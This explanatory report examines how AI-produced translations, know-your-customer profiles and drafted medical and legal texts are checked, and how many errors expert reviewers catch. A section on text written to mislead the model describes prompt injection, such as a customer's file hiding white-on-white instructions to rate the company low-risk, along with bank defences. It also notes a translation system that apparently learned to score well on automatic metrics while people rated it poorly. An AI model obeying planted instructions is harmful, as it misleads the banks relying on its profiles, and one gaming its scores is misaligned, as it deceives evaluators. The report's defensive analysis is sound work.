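In back-translation, a second system translates the translation back into the original language, and somebody compares the result with the source. It suits people who send text out, because they can read the result. An official who writes a letter in English and has it translated into Tigrinya for an applicant can have it translated back and check it. For an analyst who can't read Portuguese, back-translating a Portuguese document only produces another text she can't read, so a colleague or another model must make the comparison.

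Back-translation can reveal skipped passages, because the second system works only from the translation. It should also reveal a lost "not". But some errors disappear when the text is translated back. "Administrator" is likely to return as *administrador*, the word in the source, so the check would miss the error that matters most to the bank. Back-translation can also introduce new errors, and then somebody spends time on a translation that was right.

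#### Quality estimation

Quality estimation software predicts how people would rate a translation by comparing it with the source, without needing a human translation for reference. Some of these programs are trained specifically for this task, and others are language models instructed to look for errors.

Software that grades translations is much better at comparing translation systems than at judging single passages. *Hy-MT3* gives results from WMT's 2026 contest for such software, on scales where 1 means perfect agreement with human graders. The leading evaluators reached about 0.92 for ranking whole systems, but the best figure for score differences between translations of the same passage was 0.74. In a separate test with three translations each of 217 texts, Tencent's evaluator agreed with experts about which of two translations was better in 59.9% of pairs. That is a modest result,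 but it is higher than the 54.7% average of ten annotators with degrees in English.

High automatic scores can also be badly wrong. In 2025 the automatic methods ranked Shy-hunyuan-MT first for 15 of the 16 language pairs that people later graded, but the human graders ranked it lower in most of them. Its developers had trained it using similar automatic scores, so it may have learned to produce translations that score well. For Egyptian Arabic, the automatic methods ranked it first, but people gave it 3.2 out of 100. Systems translating into Egyptian Arabic tended to write Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written language, instead. Kocmi and colleagues think quality estimation would probably miss this type of error because it usually has no information about which language the user asked for.

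They also tested how CometKiwi-XL, a widely used program, reacts to missing text. Complete human translations of paragraphs scored 0.55 on average, which fell to 0.45 with the last quarter cut off and 0.38 with the last half cut off. But a translation missing a quarter of its text still scored nearly twice as high as the untranslated source, which scored 0.23, and a lost clause or a single missing "not" would presumably change the score far less. The result can also depend on which program is used. For 24% of translated paragraphs, the five automatic methods' rankings of the same translation differed by at least 60% of the ranking's length.

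#### A second system

The analyst can also have a different model translate the same pages, then compare the two English versions herself. Where they disagree, she knows which words to ask about. If one version has "secured" and the other "not secured", one of them must be wrong. The WMT results suggest that a second translation often gets right what the first got wrong. For most passages at least one system produced a near-perfect translation, but even the best single system often scored below 90.

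This check misses errors that both models make. Different systems wrote Swahili instead of Maasai and standard Arabic instead of Egyptian, which shows that such errors can be systematic. Two models could well both write "administrator", and their agreement would give the analyst false confidence. When the two versions differ, she cannot tell from the English alone which is right.

#### A bilingual spot check

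A colleague who reads Portuguese can settle such questions but will rarely have time to check all 120 pages. If the colleague checks ten pages at random, the chance that page 87 is among them is one in twelve. It is better to choose the passages, starting with the notes on transactions with directors and their families, every point where two machine translations disagree, and every passage on which the decision depends.

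Seeing several translations together seems to help a reviewer check them. In *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026), annotators graded English-to-Japanese translations of the same document side by side, using output from 12 models. They took less time and scored more consistently than annotators who saw one translation at a time.

Speaking both languages doesn't make somebody a reliable checker, though. When Tencent's ten annotators scored the same translations from 0 to 100, the standard deviation of their scores for each translation averaged 15.6 points. In the WMT grading, the correlation between annotators' scores ranged from 0.96 for Egyptian Arabic down to 0.23 for Chinese and 0.17 for Maasai. A researcher who rechecked the Serbian grades found invented words that nobody had marked and correct passages marked as errors. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation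 Quality Annotation* (2026) also found low agreement between people, and on some tasks language models agreed with people as much as people agreed with each other.

Much of that disagreement is probably about style and how severe an error is. Two Portuguese speakers would surely agree on whether the loan is secured. The analyst will therefore learn more by asking a colleague "Does this note name a director's relative as the borrower, and is there any security?" than by asking whether the translation is good.

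### The American rule for health care

United States law already requires a person to check certain machine translations in health programmes, such as hospitals and insurers that receive federal money. The regulation, 45 CFR 92.201(c)(3), was in force on 20 July 2026, according to eCFR's *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency*.

A qualified human translator must review a machine translation if any one of three conditions holds:

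- the text is "critical to the rights, benefits, or meaningful access" of a person with limited English
- accuracy is essential
- the source contains complex, non-literal or technical language

Nearly all medical documents would fall under at least one of the three. The rule doesn't forbid machine translation or specify how the translator should carry out the review.

According to Slator's *US Health Agency Set to Mandate Machine Translation Post-Editing for ‘Critical Text’*, when the health department proposed the rule in 2022, it accepted that machine translation had become more accurate but found that every study it reviewed reported unacceptably high error rates. Those studies predate today's models, and the best systems now match or beat professional translators on many language pairs. This weakens the department's argument about average quality, but it has less effect on the argument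 about consequences, because a patient who can't read English has no way of noticing the occasional serious error.

How the rule applies to newer uses of AI is less clear. Mondaq's *AI in Healthcare Translation and Interpretive Services*, a commentary for lawyers, finds that the wider framework neither clearly includes nor excludes AI. Slator reports that the proposal defined machine translation as automated, text-based translation between languages without a qualified human translator. Suppose a hospital's model reads a patient's Portuguese records and writes a one-page English summary. The regulation mentions translations but not summaries, and here there is no translation to review. To apply the same standard, a translator would have to read the Portuguese records and look for what the summary leaves out.

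## Know-your-customer profiles built from many sources

Before it opens an account for the Portuguese company, the bank needs more than an auditor's report. It has to compile a know-your-customer (KYC) profile, a file on who the customer is and what risk it carries. The profile must establish five things:

- identity: whether the applicant exists and is who it claims to be
- ownership: which people ultimately own or control the company
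- source of wealth: how those people came by their money
- political exposure: whether any of them holds or has held a prominent public office, or is close to somebody who does
- adverse media: whether published reports link any of them to crime, sanctions or other misconduct

The AML/CFT Industry Partnership's *Best Practices on Source of Wealth Due Diligence* (2025), guidance from Singapore's financial industry on preventing money laundering, defines source of wealth as the origin of a person's entire wealth. It advises banks to look for evidence of the largest parts of a fortune and of small sums that the rest depended on, such as a founder's first capital. A model that ranks facts by the amount of money involved could easily leave out a gift of €50,000 in 1998 that paid for a company now worth €40 million.

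Software that builds a know-your-customer profile often chooses the sources itself, by searching the web, company registers and sanctions lists, whereas a summary starts from a document that somebody has already chosen. The search can miss a fact before any summarising begins, and checking the profile against its sources won't reveal the omission, because none of them contains the fact.

One omission can also cause another. If the note on page 87 names the director's relative, the bank should search for that person too. But if the summary of the auditor's report leaves out the loan, nobody will run that search, and an article about the relative's fraud conviction will never enter the file.

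A typical system searches for sources, matches them to the right person, extracts facts, reconciles conflicts, calculates a risk score and writes a narrative, which an analyst then reviews. Even fairly reliable steps lose a lot between them. Suppose the search has an 80% chance of finding an article about a customer's conviction, and matching, extraction and writing each have a 90% chance of keeping it. The analyst then reads about the conviction with a probability of

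0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.58

### Searching for sources

Searches fail mainly by missing relevant material. *An Agentic LLM Framework for Adverse Media Screening in AML Compliance* (Chernakov, Jafarnejad and Frank, 2026) describes a system from the University of Luxembourg that reads the first ten Google results for a person's name and works only with English sources. It would probably miss a report in a Portuguese regional newspaper or an English article ranked eleventh.

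A bank can miss a sanctioned customer because of a spelling difference, even when it knows which list to search. In *Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?*, Huyut (2026) created 12,200 fictitious customer records, 1,200 of which used various forms of the names of people on the British or EU sanctions lists. Fuzzy matching, which scores how similar two spellings are, found every listed person whose name matched the list exactly, but only 69% of those with a Turkish spelling of an Arabic name, such as Abdurrahman for Abd al-Rahman. Adding an embedding search raised this to 74%. The other 26% never reached the step where a model or an analyst compares the records.

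Some systems also discard material to save work. *Advancing Risk Management in Swiss Banking* (Farkas and Fasnacht, 2026) describes a student competition in which the Swiss bank Zürcher Kantonalbank asked teams to match people in the news to bank clients. One team used GPT-4.1 mini to extract everyone mentioned in 10,000 articles, then dropped the 42% of people who had no link to risk words such as "fraud" or "accused". The filter lost none of the known high-risk people in the training data. But the team wrote the word list by hand, and the filter could miss people if newspapers write "irregular payments" instead of "fraud" for fear of a libel suit.

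### Matching documents to the right person

When matching articles to a customer, the system may attribute a stranger's crime to the customer or reject an article that is about the customer.

*OpenSanctions Pairs* (Smith, Sesodia and colleagues, 2026) describes two men on Pakistan's list of proscribed persons who have the same name and country. Only their identity numbers, addresses and fathers' names show that they are different people. A rule-based matching program still gave the pair a score of 0.98, close to the maximum for a match.

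Smith and colleagues compared that program with language models on samples from 755,540 pairs of records. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of declared matches that are correct with the share of true matches found. The program scored 91.3 out of 100 and GPT-4o scored 99.0. Both scores make the systems look better than they are, because 77% of the pairs were true matches, so a program that declared every pair a match would have scored 87.

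The program rarely missed a true match but declared too many matches. Some language models had the opposite problem; Claude Opus 4.5, for example, missed about 8% of true matches. The models' errors mostly involved names in different scripts and trivial discrepancies, such as a date that was one day off. Script can matter even when both names use the same one. In *Same Entity, Different Script* (2026), a small model recognised 35.1% of true matches between Marathi names in Latin letters, but only 8.5% when the same names were in Devanagari, the usual script for Marathi.

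Huyut also tested what happens after the search has raised an alert. Three openly available models received a written bank policy and had to clear the customer or escalate the case to an investigator. They escalated between 0.6 and 16.9 innocent people per 1,000 customers, compared with 24.4 for a simple rule that compared dates of birth. But they also cleared 1.6% to 2.2% of the sanctioned people who had triggered an alert, and the rule cleared none. (These figures leave out 21 sanctioned customers whom Huyut had accidentally given the wrong dates.)

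One of the models cleared 24 sanctioned people. In 17 of these cases it had classified the name as a variant and the date as compatible, so the policy required it to escalate. An analyst who read only the model's reasons would have found them correct. Huyut suggests using a rule to check dates and a model to assess names, but did not test the combination.

A system can also mark items as uncertain. The Hong Kong Monetary Authority describes a bank whose model labelled each item as relevant to the customer, irrelevant or "Not Sure". The "Not Sure" labels were often wrong because the training data contained few ambiguous cases, so the bank added an uncertainty threshold above which cases go to a person.

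#### Common names

Suppose a newspaper reports the fraud conviction of Peter Müller, 52, of Zurich, and a Peter Müller applies for an account. If 2,000 men in Switzerland have that name (all the numbers here are invented), the applicant has a 1 in 2,000 chance of being the convicted man, based on name alone. If one in 50 of them is the right age, 40 remain, and if a tenth of those live in Zurich, four remain. An applicant who matches the article on name, age and city therefore has only a 25% chance of being the convicted man, assuming all four are equally likely to apply. A model that treats the three matches as proof will be wrong three times out of four. A full date of birth would nearly settle the question, but the article gives only his age.

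Real alerts show the same effect. He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling Self-Improving Agents to Learn at Test Time*, tested a GPT-4o system on 11,846 cases from the payment service TikTok Pay in which a user resembled somebody on a watchlist. Only 156 cases, or 1.3%, were true matches. A version that could put up to 1,000 questions to human experts found 89.1% of the true matches and correctly cleared 80.3% of the other cases. It therefore flagged about 139 true matches and 2,308 false ones, and the share of flags that were correct was

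139 / (139 + 2,308) ≈ 0.057

About 94% of the people the system flagged were not on the watchlist, although it correctly cleared about four in five of the people who weren't listed. It also cleared 17 people who were on the list. He et al. mention that a match typically prevents the user from opening an account, so if nobody checked the flags, more than 2,000 people would be refused accounts because they resembled someone on the list.

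### Extracting facts and reconciling them

Once the system has the right documents, it has to fill in the profile's fields, and the typical error at this step is a wrong value. Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Multistage Extraction Pipeline for Long Scanned Financial Documents*, tested this step at OCBC, a Singaporean bank, on 120 scanned customer documents with about 3,000 pages. The fields included revenue, net profit and dividends. The best system searched for the relevant pages and gave only those to a small model that reads images. It got 87.3% of the fields right, compared with 55.4% when the same model received whole files.

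About one field in eight is still wrong, and a wrong figure can be hard to spot. If the model copies last year's profit from the neighbouring column, that number looks as credible as the correct one.

Tidying the data can introduce errors too. The Hong Kong Monetary Authority lists several ways for banks to handle missing values when preparing data for a model, including estimating them and marking them "Unknown". An estimate may be harmless in training data, but in a customer's profile it would be an unsupported statement. The authority also describes replacing "credit line" and "overdraft" with one standard term, which would distort the profile if the customer's contract distinguishes between them.

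Sources often disagree, and a system that keeps only one account can hide the most important finding. Suppose the company register names the director as sole owner, while a newspaper reports that a minister's brother secretly holds half the shares. One team in the Swiss competition proposed giving the most weight to official registers and court filings, less to reputable newspapers and least to company websites. That ranking is sensible in general, but here the system would accept the register's account and omit the political connection. The team also proposed having a language model point out inconsistencies, which would help the analyst more in this case. The team had no real data to test either idea.

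### Turning articles into a risk score

The Luxembourg system condenses what it finds into a single number between 0 and 1, the Adverse Media Index. For each question below, the language model receives the most relevant chunks of each retrieved page. The model answers on a scale from 0 to 1 and explains its answer:

1. How confident is it that the page describes a person with this name?
2. How negative is the description?
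3. How risky is the activity attributed to the person?

The software averages the answers to each question across all pages. The model then receives the scores and explanations and answers a final question about how risky it would be to do business with the person. That answer is the index, so no fixed formula connects it to the page scores.

Averaging can hide a serious finding. If one page out of ten describes a conviction and scores 0.9 for risk while the other nine score 0, the average is 0.09. The model may correct for this in its final judgement, since it also receives the individual scores, but it isn't required to. The first question is also a weakness because it is about the name. A page about the convicted Peter Müller would score close to 1 on it for every Peter Müller who applies, unless the model happens to use other details.

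Chernakov and colleagues tested the system on four groups: computer scientists who publish a great deal, people with political exposure, people on regulators' watchlists (after a fine or a ban, for example) and people under American sanctions. These are the average scores:

| Group | GPT-4.1-Mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Grok 4.1 Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer scientists | 0.029 | 0.028 | 0.015 |
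| Politically exposed | 0.063 | 0.087 | 0.073 |
| Regulators' watchlists | 0.167 | 0.169 | 0.179 |
| Sanctioned | 0.730 | 0.819 | 0.863 |

All three models put the groups in the expected order, with a large gap between the first and last, but these two groups are the easiest to tell apart. A sanctioned person's misconduct is public by definition, and a web search may well return the sanctions notice itself. A bank would find such people anyway by checking the sanctions list. For a prolific computer scientist, the first ten results are papers and university pages.

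The customers who matter most for this kind of search are on no list and appear in perhaps one local article. The closest group in the test is people on regulators' watchlists, whose average score was below 0.2 with every model. Either the search often missed the regulator's action or the models scored it as minor, and the averages can't show which. Chernakov and colleagues also plot the distribution of scores in each group, so a reader can estimate what share of the watchlisted or sanctioned people would fall below a given cut-off, but they don't recommend a cut-off or state a miss rate.

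### Writing and reviewing the narrative

Models are most likely to invent details in the narrative. In *Co-Investigator AI*, Naik, Dintakurthi and colleagues (2025) gave raw case data to models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 and asked for suspicious activity reports, which American banks must send to the authorities. The drafts were coherent in simple cases. In cases with several people and long transaction histories, the models invented contacts and transactions even when told to add nothing, and checking the drafts took up all the time saved. Naik and colleagues don't say how many inventions they found, and much better models have since appeared.

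One bank in the Hong Kong trials trained a model on 1,000 such narratives. Its scores on BLEU and ROUGE, which measure only how closely its wording matches that of expert-written reports, rose from below 0.02 to above 0.86 on a scale from 0 to 1. The Hong Kong Monetary Authority calls this excellent performance, but a draft that confused the payer with the payee in one transfer would score almost as high. The scores show that the model learned how the bank writes, but they are much weaker evidence that its facts were right.

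The analyst comes last and can review only what the earlier steps pass on. If a model clears some alerts and escalates others, she spends her time on the escalated ones. Huyut recommends drawing review samples from the cleared alerts instead, to find customers the model wrongly cleared.

### What "no adverse media found" means

A profile often contains the sentence "No adverse media found". This describes the result of a search, so it can be true even if three newspapers have accused the customer of fraud and the search missed their articles. A second model that checked the sentence against the retrieved pages would not flag it, because none of those pages contains anything adverse.

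How much the sentence tells the analyst depends on how good the search was. Let *p* be the probability, before the search, that adverse reports about the customer exist, and *d* the probability that the system would find them if they did. If the system finds nothing, the probability that such reports exist is

p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

The analyst reads the same wording whenever a search finds no adverse reports, but the strength of that evidence depends on how many such reports the system would find. Suppose that 2% of similar customers have adverse reports. If the system would find 80% of such reports, an empty result lowers the probability that this customer has one from 2% to 0.4%. If the reports would be in Portuguese and the system searches in English, it might find only 10% of them, and an empty result would lower the probability only to 1.8%.

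A search can come back empty for several reasons:

- Nobody has published anything adverse.
- The article exists, but under another spelling, in another language or too far down the results.
- The search found the article, but the software couldn't open it. The Luxembourg system excludes pages that it fails to read.
- The software read the article and wrongly decided that it was about somebody else.

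A more informative sentence might read, "A search on 3 December for two spellings of the name, in English and Portuguese, returned 40 results. The software opened 31 and rejected two reports of fraud because the person's age did not match." The analyst can check the two rejected reports and decide whether nine unopened pages are too many. Software can record all of this automatically, without relying on a language model to reproduce it.

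The narrative can also distort a search result. If it changes "No adverse media found" to "The customer has no adverse media", it turns a statement about the search into one about the customer. "No political exposure identified" and "no match on sanctions lists" can be distorted in the same way.

### Time saved and errors published

Banks publish how much time these systems save more readily than how often they are wrong. The Hong Kong Monetary Authority says banks in its trial programme reported cutting the time to prepare suspicious transaction reports and case narratives by 30% to 80%. It also says users rated 86% of the outputs favourably, but a user can rate a draft favourably without knowing what it left out.

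Bank of Singapore uses a tool that writes source-of-wealth reports from documents that its relationship managers upload. In *Bank of Singapore deploys agentic AI tool to automate source of wealth*, which Finextra published unedited, the bank says the tool cut the time for a report from ten days to one hour. The bank also describes the reports as substantially more accurate but gives no figure.

| System | Source of the figures | Time | Errors |
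|---|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong trials, suspicious transaction reports | Participating banks | 30% to 80% less | No error rate |
| Bank of Singapore, source of wealth | The bank | Ten days to one hour | No error rate |
| TikTok Pay, name matching | He and colleagues, some of them at its parent company | 12 minutes to less than half a minute per case | Missed 6% to 20% of true matches and wrongly flagged 12% to 28% of other cases |
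| OCBC, data extraction | Han and colleagues, at the bank | About the same as reading whole files | 12.7% of fields wrong |

OCBC owns Bank of Singapore, but its figure for extracting single fields can't stand in for the missing error rate of finished source-of-wealth reports.

The Singapore tool also compares customers' claims with benchmarks such as typical salaries and company revenues. This can expose implausible claims, but a plausible claim may still be false. A customer who claims to have earned €300,000 as a finance director may be citing a normal salary for a job they never held. The AML/CFT Industry Partnership warns banks not to mistake benchmarks for corroboration, and advises using them only after establishing the customer's link to the employer or company.

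The Hong Kong banks took several measures against unsupported statements. They told models to use only the supplied documents and to list the sentences that supported each answer. One bank set the temperature between 0.1 and 0.3. Another had its model write placeholders, which ordinary software replaced with the correct names and values from a database. The authority says careful instructions reduce unsupported statements but do not guarantee their absence, and it recommends combining such instructions with retrieval and further training.

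These measures do little about omissions, and some could make them worse. Under one of the authority's sample instructions, the model categorises a transaction only when its confidence is high. That prevents wrong labels, but a similar rule in a customer profile could remove the doubtful payments that an analyst ought to see. Including them and marking them as uncertain would be safer.

### Text written to mislead the model

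A bank's customer supplies many of the documents in the file and may have a strong reason to deceive the model that summarises them, which patients rarely have when a model summarises their consultations.

The simplest method is to publish favourable text, such as press releases, paid articles and friendly interviews, which can push an old court report out of the first ten search results. Chernakov and colleagues list search engine optimisation (making pages rank higher) among the influences on their system that they can't control. Flattering pages that reach the first ten also lower the average scores for negativity and risk.

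A customer can also hide instructions to the language model in a document, a form of prompt injection. The model receives both its user's instructions and the customer's documents as text, so it may follow a sentence in a document as if it were an instruction from the user. For example, an uploaded file might contain an instruction to describe the company as low-risk, written in white letters on a white background so that an analyst who opens the file sees nothing unusual.

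The Hong Kong Monetary Authority lists the defences that some banks in its trials adopted:

- keeping the bank's instructions strictly separate from retrieved documents and users' input
- having a second model look for malicious text before the main model reads it
- judging what a text is trying to achieve, since a list of forbidden words is easy to avoid
- monitoring for attacks and rejecting requests outside the system's purpose

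It gives no figures for how many attacks these defences stop. The banks also check that a model's output has the required format, but "low risk" in the right field passes that check even if a hidden instruction caused the model to write it.

Checking for hidden instructions does not help against a flattering article, which contains none. The bank needs sources that the customer did not write, and the AML/CFT Industry Partnership advises giving priority to independent documents when testing customers' claims. Audited accounts and tax notices are useful for this reason, but a customer willing to plant text may also be willing to alter a PDF. The bank should therefore get the most important documents directly from their issuers, or at least confirm them with the issuers.

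## How many errors expert reviewers catch

The analyst who approves a customer's profile, the doctor who signs a note and the official who decides an asylum claim are each the last person who could notice an error in the model's text. How much protection they give depends on their catch rate, the share of errors they find and correct. Researchers have measured this rate mainly in doctors, usually by planting errors and counting how many the doctors miss.

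### Automation bias, inattention and justified trust

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on automated output while discounting information that contradicts it. Researchers first described it in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025) explains that a reviewer can accept an error the machine made, such as the invented subsidiary in Madeira, or overlook something the machine missed, such as the loan on page 87.

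Automation bias accounts only for what a reviewer overlooks because a machine has already done the work. A tired analyst also overlooks things through ordinary inattention, whoever wrote the summary. A miss rate on its own combines the two, so measuring automation bias requires having reviewers judge the same cases with and without the machine and comparing the results.

Trusting a tool that is usually right can also be sensible. If one model gets 98 facts in 100 right and another gets 80, an analyst uses her time well by checking the first less closely, even though she'll miss some of its errors. Her trust is justified if it fits the tool's record on this kind of case and her decisions are better overall.

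The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2025) announced a study in which radiologists detected breast cancer on mammograms more accurately with AI support. *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*, from the radiology news site AuntMinnie, reports that with the AI they spent more time on the areas it flagged and less on the rest of the breast. This focus can help when the AI has flagged the right area, but it can do harm when the cancer is somewhere else.

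*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine recruited online workers for tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The four that found no bias all tested experts on tasks from their own field, and three other studies of experts on familiar tasks found much weaker evidence of bias. A bank can therefore learn little about its analysts from studies of laypeople.

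### Doctors reviewing drafted replies

Biro and colleagues, who also audited AI scribes, ran a separate experiment in 2025 on replies to patients. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises the design. Twenty primary care physicians from 13 sites around Baltimore and Washington read 18 messages from patients, each with a reply drafted by AI, and could edit the reply before "sending" it. Fourteen of the drafts were sound. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the faults in the other four:

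- a misspelt drug name
- outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination
- a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- a reply that treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug

On average, the 20 physicians missed two thirds of the four faulty drafts. At least 13 physicians missed each draft, and only one corrected all four. Depending on the draft, 35% to 45% of the physicians sent it unedited.

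At least 13 physicians missed the fault in each faulty draft, and at most nine sent that draft unedited, so at least four edited it and still left the fault in. A record of edits is therefore poor evidence that a reviewer has checked the substance.

In a survey afterwards, 90% of the physicians said they trusted the drafts and 75% considered them safe to use. Neither such ratings nor reviewers' own error counts show how many errors remain in the documents they sign, since the counts include only the errors reviewers noticed. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey that included 141 British general practitioners who used AI note-takers, 44% said they found errors in 10% to 30% of the documentation.

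Biro and colleagues suspect that the 14 sound drafts made the physicians less vigilant, since people become more complacent as a tool becomes more reliable. If so, physicians could catch a smaller share of errors in daily use, where drafts with serious errors are presumably rarer than four in 18. But they might also take more care at work, since no real patient was at risk in the experiment. All the physicians worked from drafts, so the results can't show whether they missed errors because of automation bias, inattention or gaps in knowledge.

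The physicians caught between a quarter and a third of both the omissions and the objective errors. Fox and colleagues take this as a sign that people don't share the particular tendency to miss omissions that they found in LLM judges. That may be right, but the evidence comes from four drafts, and the physicians could see the patient's own message next to the reply. A doctor who reads a description of ketoacidosis can recognise the danger from training, even if the draft doesn't mention it. An analyst who reads a summary of a long document, but not the page with the omitted information, doesn't have that help.

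### Radiologists searching reports for errors

Reviewers catch more errors when told to look for them. In *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model* (2026), Shen, Wu and colleagues planted errors in some real reports from a hospital in Guangzhou. Twelve radiologists, working without AI, then searched 100 reports, half of them faulty, for 64 planted errors. The researchers compared the radiologists with the language model DeepSeek-R1.

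Twelve of the errors were omissions. In a typical one, the body of the report describes fluid in the sinuses, but the conclusion reads "Normal study". Dropping the "no" from "no fracture" also counted as an omission.

| Reader | All 64 errors, average | Lowest and highest | 12 omissions, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior radiologists (4) | 80.9% | 71.9% to 93.8% | 75.0% |
| Attending radiologists (4) | 68.4% | 65.6% to 70.3% | 66.7% |
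| Residents, still in training (4) | 45.3% | 35.9% to 53.1% | 43.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1, instructions only | 60.9% | | 25.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1, with six example reports | 84.4% | | 100% |

(The paper's abstract puts one resident at 25% for omissions, but its detailed counts show five out of 12.)

The residents missed more than half of the errors, while the seniors missed about a fifth. Overall, the 12 radiologists found 61.8% of the omissions and 64.8% of all errors, so omissions were hardly more difficult to find than errors in general. The model's score on omissions depended heavily on whether it had been given examples, though 12 omissions are too few for a precise rate.

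Two radiologists can have similar catch rates and still find different errors. Two of the attending radiologists found 44 and 42 of the 64 errors, but their agreement on which ones was close to chance, with a kappa of 0.02.

The radiologists' task was easier than most casework. They knew they were looking for errors, and they could find an omission by comparing two parts of one short report. Even the fastest averaged 109 seconds per report, and the slowest averaged 193. The equivalent for an analyst would be a two-page summary that mentions the loan on its first page but leaves it out of the conclusion. She has a fair chance of noticing that, but a loan that appears nowhere in the summary is much harder to notice.

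### Cancers that the software didn't mark

The closest measurement of how experts respond to a silent omission comes from a study of mammograms. In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten readers from the British breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, examined 60 mammograms. Six weeks later they examined the same 60, this time with commercial software that marked suspicious areas.

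The researchers had deliberately included 14 cancers that the software missed. On those cases the readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers found, fell from 71% without the software to 39% with it, or from about ten of the 14 to five or six. Because the same people read the same images both times, the 71% already reflects their usual inattention, and the 32-point drop is a fair estimate of the effect of the software's failure to mark these cancers.

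Another possible explanation for part of the fall is that the readers had become more reluctant to call a woman back in the second round, which would lower the number of cancers found and raise the number of healthy women cleared. The test also contained 14 cases in which the software marked something harmless, and the readers correctly cleared 21% of these without the software and 39% with it.

The eye-tracking results count somewhat against this. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that on cancers the software missed, readers' eyes fixed on fewer points per second (0.44, compared with 0.47). Hall's *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (2026) quotes Taib and colleagues, who attribute the undetected cancers to reduced search effort and found no change in eye movements when the software was right. Still, the 6% drop in fixations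 is small compared with the fall in sensitivity.

The software was wrong in 28 of the 60 cases, far more often than a hospital would tolerate, so the overall results are weak evidence about screening in practice. The readers also had limited experience with AI, and readers who have learned where a product fails might do better.

The software left no mark on the mammogram when it missed a cancer, just as a model that drops the loan leaves no sentence about it in the summary. The important similarity is that in both cases the evidence is in the source, and the reviewer has to find it without a prompt. The radiologist has an advantage, since the whole image is on the screen, while the analyst would have to open a 120-page report in Portuguese. But an unmarked mammogram suggests that there is nothing to find, whereas analysts know that a two-page summary leaves things out, so they may be more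 alert.

Readers can also accept a machine's wrong answer. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers gave correct ratings 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

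Taib and colleagues' readers, by contrast, coped well with false marks, perhaps because a mark only shows the reader where to look, while Dratsch and colleagues' system supplied the finished rating. A sentence in a summary is more like the rating. Fluent prose might make people trust it even more, but the studies reviewed in *Augmentation or erosion?* didn't test that directly.

### More encouraging results

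In some studies, reviewers corrected most of the errors in a machine's draft, or at least did no worse with a draft than without one. In *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting*, Acosta, Dogra and colleagues (2024) gave three radiology-trained readers 20 chest scans. The readers wrote their reports either from the usual template or from a GPT-4 draft, and half of the drafts contained one to three planted errors. The finished reports averaged 0.27 clinically significant errors with a draft and 0.38 with the template, a difference that could easily be chance. The median reporting time was 435 seconds with a draft and 573 with the template.

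The comparison covers 59 reports, so it could have missed a substantial effect in either direction, and four of the seven researchers worked part-time for a company that makes radiology AI. The design may also explain the good result. The readers worked from the source throughout, because they had to examine the scan to finish the report, and the software highlighted every abnormal finding in the draft.

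*For the record*, a review of AI note-taking, cites a much larger improvement. Human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%, removing about seven in eight. Speech recognition often turns a misheard word into nonsense, which a reader can spot without going back to the recording.

*Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* found one invented item in 50 drafts, a record of a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians who reviewed that draft removed the item, and the least experienced physician left it in. That detection rate is well above the one in the experiment with patient messages, but it is based on a single, rather conspicuous error.

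### Lawyers, translators and analysts

Outside medicine, few studies count how many known errors an expert finds in a model's text. Most of the evidence about lawyers comes from individual incidents. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) describes how a senior Australian barrister apologised to the Supreme Court of Victoria after citing non-existent, AI-generated judgments in a murder case. Such cases show that errors get past lawyers, but they don't give a catch rate, because nobody has counted the invented judgments that other lawyers caught before filing.

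*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) reports that when language models took the written examination for members of Poland's National Board of Appeal, their judgments frequently contained serious citation errors, including references to statutes that don't exist. The judgments at first seemed legally valid to the examiners, who corrected that impression on closer reading. A reviewer with many files to clear may not read that closely.

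*From Process to Evidence* (2026) explains why the lack of error rates matters to lawyers. American professional guidance permits less checking of an AI tool when earlier testing gives a reasonable basis for relying on it. To use that permission, a lawyer needs error rates for the tool and the task, which she rarely has. Her certification that she reviewed a filing shows that a review took place, but not that it caught the errors.

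Studies of translators who correct machine translations usually count the errors that remain. In *Machine Translation and Post-Editing* (2026), texts that translators had corrected still averaged 2.6 terminology errors, about a third of all the errors left. Experts in language technology left fewer terminology errors but seemed to make more errors in conveying the content. *Beyond Human-Only* (2024) found that human correction lowers the total number of errors, but the researchers couldn't easily tell whether a translator had fixed a particular error. The total can fall even when the translator introduces new errors.

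The Hong Kong trials did not report what share of errors bank analysts caught. The asylum pilot described in the next section is the closest thing to an experiment in casework. Until someone plants errors in customer profiles and counts how many the analysts find, banks have to rely on estimates from studies of doctors.

### Errors left after review

Suppose that 5% of the profiles a model writes have a material omission, and that analysts catch a third of these, as the physicians did with faulty drafts. The 5% is invented. Of 1,000 profiles, 50 have an omission. The analysts send about 17 of those back and approve the other 33, along with the 950 sound ones. The share of approved profiles that still have a material omission is

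33.3 / (1,000 − 16.7) ≈ 0.034

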